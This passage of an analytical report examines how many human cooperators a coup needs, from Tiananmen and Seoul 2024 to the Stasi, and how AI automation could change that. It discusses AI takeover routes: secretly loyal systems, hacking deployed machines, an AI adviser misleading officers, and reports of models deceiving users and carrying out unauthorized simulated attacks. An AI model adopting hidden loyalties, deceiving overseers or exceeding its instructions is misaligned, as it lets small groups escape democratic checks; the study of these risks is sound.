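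The leadership also had plenty of other troops. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) reports that it mobilized between 180,000 and 250,000, so Xu's 15,000 were 6 to 8 percent of the total. Xu's defiance was one reason party elders called up so many. A former party researcher also told Jacobs and Buckley that the leaders disconnected many of the special telephones senior officials used to talk to one another, which would have made it harder for one refusal to encourage others.

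Xu Qinxian, who went to prison for four years, was not the only officer with doubts. Seven generals signed a petition against using force, but according to Torigian they had retired, so they had no troops to withhold. One of Xu Feng's former soldiers told Jacobs and Buckley that Xu Feng, who commanded a division, kept his men in the eastern suburbs on the night of the crackdown and pretended that their radio had failed. The leadership could still succeed without one division and after one failed attempt. Crowds stopped the troops on 20 May, but commanders withdrew them, lectured them for about ten days and sent them in again on 3 June. The army took the square, and estimates of the number of civilians it killed range from the hundreds to more than 1,000.

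### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, attempted a self-coup on 3 December 2024. He declared martial law at 22:27 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he lift it.

Many people obeyed at first. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, according to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law. Prosecutors found that the head of the special forces, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, sent 269 soldiers from one airborne brigade, and that the brigade's commander had more than 50,000 live rounds loaded onto vehicles, the Asia Business Daily reports. The people who held back were mostly colonels, lawyers and heads of agencies. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names the main ones.

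| Who | What superiors wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Clearance for helicopters to cross Seoul | Refused three times |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Removal of lawmakers from the Assembly | Told his troops not to cross the bridge leading there |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other legal officers | Seizure of the election commission's servers | Objected that it was illegal |
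| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young | A joint police and military situation room | Advised that the order was illegal; her corps sent no troops |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | A police deployment and the arrest of lawmakers | Sent the police but did not help with arrests |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy intelligence chief | Help with arrests | Did nothing |

Colonel Kim's refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, and Won argues that this gave enough lawmakers time to reach the building. They voted against martial law at 01:02. The delay was probably not enough on its own, because the soldiers still had 82 minutes between landing at 23:40 and the vote. Much of that time passed without a clear order to use force. The brigade's commander testified that only between 00:50 and 01:00 did Kwak tell him to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out, according to The Asia Business Daily's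 *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Kwak himself testified that the order came from Yoon (The Korea Times, 2025), while the former defence minister denied that anyone had given it.

Other things also went wrong for Yoon. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and the trial court later found that the plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force. We therefore cannot tell which refusals the attempt could have survived.

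In both cases, the compliance of hundreds or thousands of people depended on one lawyer's advice, which did not always favor refusal. Ryu's opinion helped to keep an army corps out of the operation. In the Seoul police command center, officers were arguing over the martial law decree when a deputy chief with legal training told them that it was binding in an emergency. The Seoul police chief then ordered them by radio to follow it, according to testimony in The Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*.

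On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. It sentenced the former defence minister to 30 years and Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, to 12. The court held Cho responsible for the blockade even though he had not helped with the arrests, so he counts as both a cooperator and someone who refused. It acquitted a retired colonel and a senior police official for lack of evidence that they had known and shared the purpose of the operation. Just Security takes this as a sign that the judges examined each defendant's state of mind. Their reasoning resembles the distinction between witting and unwitting cooperators.

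These judgments are not final. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have asked it for the death penalty, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In a separate case, an appeals court sentenced Yoon on 4 December 2026 to 23 years for sending drones into North Korea. It found that the flights were meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). A North Korean attack could have been a shared event in Yoon's favor, because officers who doubted the order in December 2024 might have followed it if the country had seemed to be under threat.

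### Defections in mass campaigns

Three cases are too few to show how often refusals decide the outcome. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the best-known attempt to measure this, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns that won over part of the security forces were about 46 times more likely to succeed than those that did not.

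That figure makes more sense as a ratio of odds than of probabilities. If it were a ratio of probabilities, a campaign without defections could succeed at most about 2 percent of the time. As a ratio of odds, it would mean that defections raise a 10 percent chance of success to about 84 percent.

Defections are probably partly a result of a campaign's success as well as a cause of it, because soldiers who expect a regime to fall have a good reason to leave it. Chenoweth and Stephan also counted only large-scale failures to carry out orders. Xu Qinxian's refusal would not qualify, and perhaps none of the refusals in Seoul would either. Their data therefore support the claim that regimes fall when many of their armed men stop obeying, but do not show how many must disobey or whether a few would be enough.

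Later work has weakened some of the original findings. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. Alexei Anisin argued in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) that the original data left out relevant campaigns and used the wrong criteria to separate violent campaigns from nonviolent ones. This dispute is mainly about whether nonviolence works better than violence, and it casts much less doubt on the link between defections and success. However, a lower success rate might mean that regimes have become better at keeping their forces loyal.

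### Most people obey

A usurper may not have to worry much about refusals, because most people follow orders even when they could safely decline. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is a history of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men. In July 1942 its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had orders to round up the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and shoot all except the men fit for work. A lieutenant refused in advance and received other duties. Trapp then told his men that any of the older ones who did not feel up to the task could step out, and about a dozen did. Others dropped out during the shooting, which killed about 1,500 people, but Browning estimates that at least 80 percent of the men assigned to shoot carried on.

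A dozen refusals among 500 men is a compliance rate of 97.6 percent. If every man had been essential and each had complied independently at that rate, the operation would have had about one chance in 190,000 of succeeding. But no single man was essential, because those who stayed could shoot for longer. Even the 20 percent who may have dropped out later made little difference.

How far this applies to a seizure of power is uncertain. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), blamed the men's antisemitism much more than the pressure to conform that Browning emphasized. If Goldhagen was right, the same men might have been less willing to shoot other Germans. But most of the police and soldiers in Seoul went where their superiors sent them, and soldiers in Beijing fired on their fellow citizens, so it would be rash to rely on a general refusal.

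A small number of people may be enough to defend a constitution. Won's account of Seoul identifies about a dozen people who refused or stalled, compared with more than 2,000 police and soldiers who went to the Assembly. This comparison is biased because people look for heroes after a failed attempt, and officers facing an inquiry have reason to remember their own reluctance. Still, several of the people who refused in Seoul controlled something the operation needed that night, such as airspace or a column of troops, whereas the dozen men who stepped out at Józefów controlled only their own rifles.

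Whether someone is essential depends on whether the usurper can find a substitute before the deadline, which is the r in the earlier calculation. Xu Qinxian's high rank did not make him essential, because China's leaders removed him overnight and had another two weeks before the final assault. Yoon had a little over two and a half hours between his declaration and the vote, and Colonel Kim used up 40 minutes of that time.

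## How automated enforcement changes the number for a human faction

In Seoul, the helicopters needed a colonel's clearance to cross the city, and he refused three times. An automated clearance system that followed the president's orders would have let them through at once, while one that followed only lawful orders might have kept them out all night. Automation could therefore reduce or increase the number of people a usurper has to win over, depending on which orders the system follows.

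### The argument

The most detailed case for expecting a reduction is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers now depend on many people to enforce their will.
2. AI systems could do those people's work.
3. A few people could make those systems obey them.
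4. Those few would therefore need fewer human supporters.

The argument, published in April 2025, concerns AI systems far more capable than those that existed then. These systems would outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and would control robots that could fully replace soldiers.

Forethought describes several ways the third premise could come true. Leaders could openly have systems built to follow their orders. Someone inside an AI company could give a system a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve the army or the government while working for somebody else. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over machines that others had deployed. Forethought also considers a group that secretly builds its own automated force and so doesn't need the state's machines.

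A usurper would not have to control every machine. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. That fits the historical record, but those battalions won because thousands of other armed people held back. A usurper with a few battalions of machines would also have to keep the remaining forces out of the fight.

Once in power, the usurper could replace even close allies with AI systems. Forethought also expects strikes to be much less effective, because AI workers could do the strikers' jobs. In Berlin in 1920, they could have run the power stations and released the state bank's money.

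Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar argument about repression in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. An autocracy that relied on AI would not face those limits. He also worries that although democracies have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own population, a small group might get around them because AI tools need so few operators.

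His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. This fear is about the number of irreplaceable people, not the size of the army. If each of them has a 95 percent chance of complying, the rate used earlier, reducing their number from ten to two raises an order's chance of going through from about 60 percent to about 90 percent.

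Some critics doubt Amodei's motives. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulations that would mainly hurt its open-model competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, has also accused the company of fearmongering. Amodei rejects the charge, and in his essay he lists AI companies among the possible usurpers, though he notes that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Readers can check the three premises without settling anyone's motives.

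### How many people enforcement takes

East Germany is a good test of the first premise because its secret police, the Stasi, left detailed personnel records. According to the BStU, the German agency that held those records, the Stasi had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators (informers) by 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million. That is about one full-time employee for every 176 people, or one for every 57 if informers are included.

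At the same rates, the invented state of 10 million people would have about 57,000 full-time secret police and 118,000 informers. The informers alone would number almost twice its 60,000 soldiers and police. The informer rate is based on an estimate of the actual number of informers, which DW reports historians had previously put at 174,000.

These figures show how many people East Germany's leaders hired, which may be far more than they needed. By the 1980s the Stasi was the largest secret-police apparatus in the world relative to population, according to Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi*. Every other police state of the time therefore managed with a smaller share of its people in its secret police.

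The Stasi's size also did not save the East German regime, which ran short of people willing to use force. In Leipzig in October 1989, the commanders decided not to attack the demonstrators. Citizens began to occupy the Stasi's offices on 4 December and stormed its Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. Automated surveillance does not directly replace people willing to use force, so an AI system that replaced all 189,000 informers would not have changed the commanders' decision unless it had also changed what they expected to happen.

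The first premise also depends on people restraining the rulers they work for. It can hold even if only some people refuse orders, as long as a few of them are impossible to replace in time. *Liberty by Design* makes a stronger claim, that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order, and that this limits a commander's ability to stage a coup. That is too optimistic as a general rule, since soldiers in Beijing and most of the policemen at Józefów obeyed such orders. The paper also mentions whistleblowers. An employee who carries out an illegal order can still tell the public about it, so even obedient staff are a risk to a usurper who needs secrecy.

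### Surveillance and policing

The best evidence on the second premise comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether facial-recognition AI helps local police prevent unrest. For each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) and quarter, they combined records of police purchases with a database of protests and other unrest reported in the news.

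Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest raised purchases in the next quarter by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because the places with the most of it also have the most unrest. A simple comparison of places could make facial recognition look useless or harmful even when it works.

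Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, since a thunderstorm can affect whether people gather but isn't caused by police purchases. They started with 18 weather variables and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. They then compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in places with different amounts of police AI.

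Weather that favored unrest had a smaller effect on unrest where the police already had more AI. One additional standard deviation of AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, or by about half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not just reflect competent local government.

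The evidence is fairly good but not conclusive. Nobody controlled the weather, but the police chose where to buy AI. The basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, although it reaches the 5 percent level with a full set of controls. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

The most relevant finding for counting cooperators is that police forces hired significantly fewer people a year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. AI seems to have replaced some patrol officers while creating work for people who could analyze its output.

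Lower hiring shrinks a police force slowly. If the invented state stopped recruiting and lost 5 percent of its soldiers and police each year to retirement and resignation, it would take seven years to go from 60,000 to 42,000. The Chinese forces reduced hiring without stopping it, so any decline from this cause would be slower still.

*AI-tocracy* is also about public unrest, not coups by insiders. Using cameras to recognize protesters does not make a general loyal, but it could still affect his decisions indirectly. If surveillance had kept most of the Moscow crowd at home in 1991, the defence minister would have had less reason to halt his troops.

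More capable systems could do much more of the Stasi's work. Amodei thinks a powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, even people who had never said so explicitly. Forethought estimates that AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system by 2030, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The Stasi had about 280,000 employees and informers, who could not work around the clock. The second premise is therefore most convincing for the parts of enforcement that involve reading and listening.

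### Armed force

Replacing soldiers is harder. In January 2026 Amodei described the drones in the Russia-Ukraine war as not yet fully autonomous. People still launch, supervise and repair unmanned aircraft.

How much a usurper gains from automation depends on how many people each system needs. Suppose a group of drones does the work of ten soldiers but takes four people to operate and maintain. If the invented state replaced 18,000 soldiers and police with such drones, it would need 7,200 people to run them. Its enforcement staff would fall from 60,000 to 49,200, rather than to the 42,000 it would reach if the drones needed no staff. If the work of all four people is essential, each would also matter more than a soldier did, because one refusal could ground drones that do the work of ten soldiers.

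Forethought expects robots to take over much of the physical work as well. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But Forethought acknowledges that robots will need significant technical progress to match people at every task, so the second premise is much weaker for soldiers and prison guards than for informers.

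### Hacking and the "minimum viable coalition"

AI has advanced faster in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into and move through without help. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the faster trend.

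Claude Mythos also became the first model to complete all of the institute's simulated attacks, The Decoder reports. These tests are easier than an attack on a well-defended real network. Experts build each simulated network around a chain of weaknesses, starting from the attacker's first access. According to AISI, the simulated networks have no active defenders, and setting off alerts carries no penalty.

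These results support the second premise for one kind of specialist. A group that once needed a team of expert hackers may now need only one person with unrestricted access to a model. The results are much weaker evidence about control of a state, because they involve a simulated network rather than an army, and breaking into a network does not make people obey.

The 2026 post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* discusses Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public. It argues that such a model reduces the "minimum viable coalition" needed to cause targeted political disruption, because a small group can act faster and with less expertise.

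The claim is plausible if it is limited to disruption. In the post's account, the group still relies on political, bureaucratic or security relationships to claim authority afterwards. Suppose 5 of the 20 plotters in the invented state were there only for their technical skills, and AI makes them unnecessary. At the rate of leaks assumed earlier, the chance of keeping the plan secret for six months rises from 30 to 40 percent. The plotters still face 59,500 armed bystanders, who don't have to obey a group that has only shut something down. The disruption might even unite the bystanders against the plotters.

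The post's larger concern is who controls access. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies so that they could repair weaknesses in important systems first. The post accepts this as sensible but objects to a private company deciding who could use a strategically important technology and who could defend against it. A commenter compares the model to a radio station in Libya in 1969, because others have a reason to capture it while only one group has it. The comparison draws on Singh's theory of coups, although plotters can use a radio station to tell every officer that the coup has won, which they cannot do with a hacking tool alone.

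A plot that depends on exclusive access might have only months to act, though it is uncertain how long such an advantage lasts. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap later narrowed. It warns that this does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

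### Whom the machines would obey

The open route to control looks the most realistic because a leader may have a legitimate reason to ask for obedience. A head of state, for example, is often the formal commander of the armed forces. Forethought adds that it is hard to specify what a military system should do when two authorities disagree about the law, and that a government at war might deploy machines before anyone has worked that out.

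Training a system to follow the law would help, but the system would not always refuse. The deputy police chief in Seoul told his colleagues that the martial law decree was binding, and a machine might have reached the same conclusion. If every police unit had used the same system, they would all have acted on that conclusion, without an officer like Colonel Kim to disagree.

The evidence for secret loyalties is weaker. Forethought wrote in 2025 that AI systems could already deceive users about their intentions, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. Hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would have been very difficult. Forethought expects this to become easier once AI systems do most AI development, because fewer people will see what is happening. Detection methods should also improve, so it is unclear whether concealment or detection will gain the advantage.

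An officer who buys, deploys or maintains a machine secretly loyal to a faction would be a new kind of unwitting cooperator. The soldiers at Istanbul's airport could still change their minds when they learned the truth, but by the time this officer learns it, his refusal may no longer matter.

Hacking would require a large lead over the defenders. Forethought thinks such a lead could be decisive if most military systems came from a single developer and shared the same weaknesses. The danger is much smaller if a country uses several independent systems, since control of one would not give control of the others.

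All these routes depend on the machines doing what the usurper wants. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A usurper can't count on a system that goes beyond its instructions, even if that system has no aims of its own.

Machines could also influence people without commanding weapons. Forethought describes an army whose officers all consult the same AI adviser. Whoever controls the adviser could have it tell every officer that the coup already has broad support. In the game between two officers, a trusted adviser might raise the loyal one's estimate above two-thirds, the point at which he joins. This would work only while he hears nothing to the contrary, which can be hard to ensure. The Turkish plotters of 2016, for example, could not keep the president off the air.

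### Adding machines to the coordination model

Baker and colleagues' coordination model does not include machines. The extension below is this report's own, and nobody has tested it against data.

Let a be the share of a country's coercive weight that machines supply, so people supply the other 1 − a. As before, θ is the share of the total weight that must join the plotters, or refuse to defend the government, for the government to fall.

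If the machines obey the plotters, they contribute a towards θ, and people have to contribute only the remaining θ − a. As a share of the people who are left, this is

(θ − a) / (1 − a).

If the machines obey the government, the whole of θ has to come from people, so the share is

θ / (1 − a).

With θ = 0.4 and a = 0.3, the first formula gives 0.1/0.7, or 14 percent, and the second gives 0.4/0.7, or 57 percent. Without machines, the share would be 40 percent.

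The table applies this to the invented state. It assumes that machines have replaced 18,000 of the 60,000 soldiers and police, that the machines carry the same weight as the people they replaced, and that all the people count equally. The last column shows how large the benefit of joining a successful coup (b) must be for people to join, when the loss from joining a failed one (k) is 1.

| Machines obey | People who must join or refuse | Share of the remaining people | Benefit needed (b) |
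|---|---|---|---|
| No machines exist | 24,000 of 60,000 | 40% | 0.67 |
| The plotters | 6,000 of 42,000 | 14% | 0.17 |
| Nobody, because they are switched off | 16,800 of 42,000 | 40% | 0.67 |
| The government | 24,000 of 42,000 | 57% | 1.33 |

When the government controls the machines, the plotters need as many people as before, but they have to recruit them from a smaller group and offer each person twice as much. When the plotters control the machines, they need a quarter as many people and can offer each of them a quarter as much.

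Enough automation makes people irrelevant to the outcome. Plotters who control the machines need no one else once a, the machines' share of the weight, reaches θ, which is 0.4 here. A government that controls them can survive even if every soldier and police officer refuses orders, once a is above 1 − θ, or 0.6. A stronger government needs less automation. If θ is 0.7, it is safe once machines supply just over 30 percent of the weight.

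The two sides may each control some of the machines. If a fraction q obeys the plotters and the rest obey the government, the share of people needed is

(θ − qa) / (1 − a).

The share of people the plotters need equals θ when q equals θ. In a state where θ is 0.4, plotters who control 40 percent of the machines need 40 percent of the people, the same as without automation. With half of the machines they need 36 percent, and with a quarter they need 46 percent.

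Machines that run the same software will probably all go to one side rather than divide like this, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they obey the plotters. Suppose the plotters need 40 percent of the people to succeed without machines but can count on only 30 percent. With machines, they succeed if the machines obey them and fail otherwise, so their chance of success is the chance that the machines obey.

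People also have to know whom the machines obey. If the plotters control the machines secretly, officers will assume that the machines will defend the government, and will behave as if 57 percent of them had to refuse. The plotters gain the machines' force immediately, but other people's expectations change only after the machines have visibly changed sides.

The formulas have the same weaknesses as the original model, and they also depend on *a*, the machines' share of weight, which nobody has measured for any country. That share could differ greatly from the share of the budget or personnel. Machines on a distant border, like a regiment stationed there, may have no effect on the night of the seizure.

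Automation favors whoever controls the machines, which will usually be the government that bought them. The machines could serve as a presidential guard whose size does not depend on how many men the ruler's tribe can supply. Building up such a guard may still be dangerous, because soldiers who expect machines to replace them could resent it, as regular armies have resented new rival forces.

For colonels planning to overthrow a president, the relevant figure in the example is probably 57 percent. In a self-coup, the president is the usurper and already commands the machines. If θ is now the share of coercive weight he needs to overcome the constitution's defenders, the figure is 14 percent. Buying the machines could therefore make a colonels' coup harder and a self-coup easier.

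### The five numbers again

The table shows how each of the five numbers changes if a usurper in the invented state controls the machines. The figure of 5 for the plotting core is also invented.

| Group | Without machines | With machines that obey the usurper | When the number falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting core | 20 | 5 | Before the seizure |
| Active force | 500 | As few as the 5 plotters | At the seizure |
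| Armed bystanders | 59,500 | About 42,000 | Before the seizure |
| Winning coalition (W) | 200 | Fewer than 200 | After the seizure |
| Enforcement staff | 60,000 | 42,000, then fewer | Partly before, mostly after |

The plotting core can shrink first, because AI systems can do planning and technical work that would otherwise require more people to know the secret. Cutting the number of plotters from 20 to 5 raises the chance of keeping the plan secret for six months from 30 to 74 percent. These figures don't count any engineers who would have to know what the machines were built to do.

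The active force could shrink by the largest proportion. In the original example, 480 of its 500 members did not know the plan, so the plotters had to deceive them or rely on their habit of obeying. Machines already in service could replace those 480 if the usurper controls enough machines near the capital. If machines cannot yet do a soldier's work, the force stays close to 500 people.

There are fewer armed bystanders because machines replaced some of them before the plot began. This helps the usurper only if the usurper controls the machines. In that case, 6,000 of the remaining 42,000 people have to join or stand aside. If the machines obey the government instead, the usurper needs 24,000 of the 42,000.

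The winning coalition is unlikely to shrink until the usurper is secure, because until then he needs commanders and ministers to bring other people with them. But they can foresee that it will shrink later. Suppose the ruler's 200 supporters learn that machines will replace them within a year, and that any rival would replace them too. They are then in the same position as supporters of a dying ruler, and keeping them loyal costs him the whole 100 million a year instead of 10.2 million.

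A ruler who can replace his supporters overnight avoids this problem, but if replacing them takes two years, there is a period when they are expensive and can still remove him. Forethought's prediction that a usurper could replace even close allies is therefore more convincing about the tenth year of a regime than the first. The prospect of being replaced also gives those allies a strong reason not to help at the start.

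The largest cut in people could come from the enforcement staff, but it takes time. A sitting president can begin years before a self-coup and present the cuts as a way to save money. A usurper from outside the government has to work with the mix of people and machines he finds, and can reduce the staff only after taking power. Informers and clerks would probably go first, since current AI is closest to doing their work. Soldiers, prison guards and the police who make arrests would stay longer, and the usurper would have to keep them obedient until machines could replace them.

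## The people an automated regime would still need

The 42,000 soldiers and police who remain in the invented state do not include anyone who trains, powers or repairs the machines. The main objection to the argument that automation lets a usurper manage with fewer people is that machines replace some cooperators but create a need for others. Suppose the machines do the work of 18,000 people, 7,200 people operate and maintain them, as in the earlier example, and another 1,800 work on the software, data centres, power supply and networks. The regime then saves 9,000 people, half the 18,000 it seemed to save.

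Some of the 1,800 are people like the electrician, who belonged to none of the five groups. If his power station supplies the computers used to watch the population, he becomes part of the enforcement staff even though his job stays the same.

### Who keeps the machines running

A group's size matters less than how long the machines keep working without it and how long the usurper needs to replace its members. The numbers and times in the table are rough guesses for the invented state.

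| Group | Number | When a refusal would hurt | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who train and update the systems | 1,000 | After months | Another supplier, later AI |
| Holders of command credentials | 10 | At once | Anyone the leader can appoint |
| Data centre, power and network staff | 800 | After hours or days | Emergency crews |
| Drone and robot crews | 7,200 | At once for operators, after weeks for repairers | New recruits, later robots |
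| Foreign makers of chips and parts | Outside the state | After a year or more | Stockpiles, other countries |

The people who train the systems have little power during a seizure. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records as undisputed that the AI company Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the military has installed it. The ruling also records that Anthropic can change the model only by training a new one to replace it. If every engineer at such a company resigned during a coup, the installed systems would keep running.

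But engineers can also refuse in advance, by training a system to reject certain orders. This refusal takes effect immediately, even if the engineers are absent. A usurper could test the system beforehand, but he would have to show the testers the illegal orders he meant to give, which would risk exposing his plan.

Employees may also object to a project while it is under way. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to recognize objects in drone footage, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Such a protest stops a project only if managers give way or too few people stay to do the work. AI company employees could also be among the first groups to shrink. Forethought expects that once AI systems can develop AI, a company's senior leaders might be the only people left with access to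 its best models.

Few people hold command credentials, the codes or accounts used to give the machines orders. If one of them refuses to use theirs, the refusal takes effect at once, but whether it lasts depends on who issues the credentials. If the leader can cancel a general's access and give it to a colonel within minutes, the general is easier to replace than Xu Qinxian was in 1989. The administrator who makes that change may then matter more than either officer.

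Staff at data centres, power stations and network operators could stop some machines within hours, although backup generators could delay this and a drone with its own computer may not need a data centre at all. A strike at an ordinary power station also cuts electricity to homes and hospitals. Staff at a data centre that serves only the police might find it easier to keep public support, because they could stop its work without hurting anybody else. The usurper could bring in emergency crews, as the authorities in Berlin did in 1920.

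Repair crews have more power the longer a regime lasts. Suppose 5 percent of the working machines break down each week and nobody repairs them. After 14 weeks, about half are out of action, and machines that did the work of 18,000 people do the work of 9,000. In the coordination model, a usurper who controlled all the machines needed 6,000 of the 42,000 remaining people. If the contest for the state reopened after 14 weeks, the total weight would be 51,000, and he would need 40 percent of it, or 20,400. The machines would supply 9,000, so he would need 11,400 people.

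Three months is a long time for mechanics to strike against a regime that still has half its machines. The Berlin strikers won in less than five days. The mechanics would need money to live on, and the regime could arrest them or force them to work.

Foreign suppliers are harder to threaten because the usurper's police can't reach them. Few countries make advanced chips, and building that industry takes longer than training mechanics. However, installed chips keep working after an embargo begins, and a usurper can stockpile more beforehand or buy them through a third country. A small state might import its drones and AI models too. Foreign companies and governments could then have more influence over its enforcement than its own generals, and they might use that influence to help the usurper.

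### The night of the seizure and the years after

Only people whose refusal takes effect within hours can affect the seizure itself. Tom Davidson, who led Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups, argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a usurper might need only a tenth of the AI systems to be secretly loyal, provided the rest do nothing in a constitutional crisis. In the invented state, a tenth of the machines would do the work of 1,800 soldiers, more than three times the original active force of 500.

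Machines that do nothing whenever the law is unclear would help plotters, as the German army's inaction helped the Kapp Putsch. But machines that intervene need some way to decide which side is lawful, and they may choose wrongly.

Over the following years, the regime depends on many more people. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because so many parts of society would not cooperate. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace those people. That answers the objection well in the long run, but only if the regime survives until the replacements are ready. Mechanics may stay hard to replace for years, but software suppliers may stay so for only a few months, judging by the one large dispute so far.

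### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had been using Claude models made for national security work since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but still refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the district court, the company argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

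The two uses Anthropic refused are close to the armed force and the informers that a usurper would want to automate, though the dispute was not about a coup.

On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's up to six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

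Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin found no reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

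A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an exclusion under a 2018 law that refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person". In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the department's decision had ample support. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's political views. At the hearing in May, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

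On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion stands until the court acts. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

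The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse and survive. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it, and officials kept discussing uses of Claude Mythos with Anthropic after calling the company a threat. A supplier probably has the most bargaining power when its competitors cannot yet match what it offers.

But Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI for long. The department had engaged four companies in July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so one refusal left three others (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the military's AI portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Changing supplier took time. OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it, and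 then only for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). By September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

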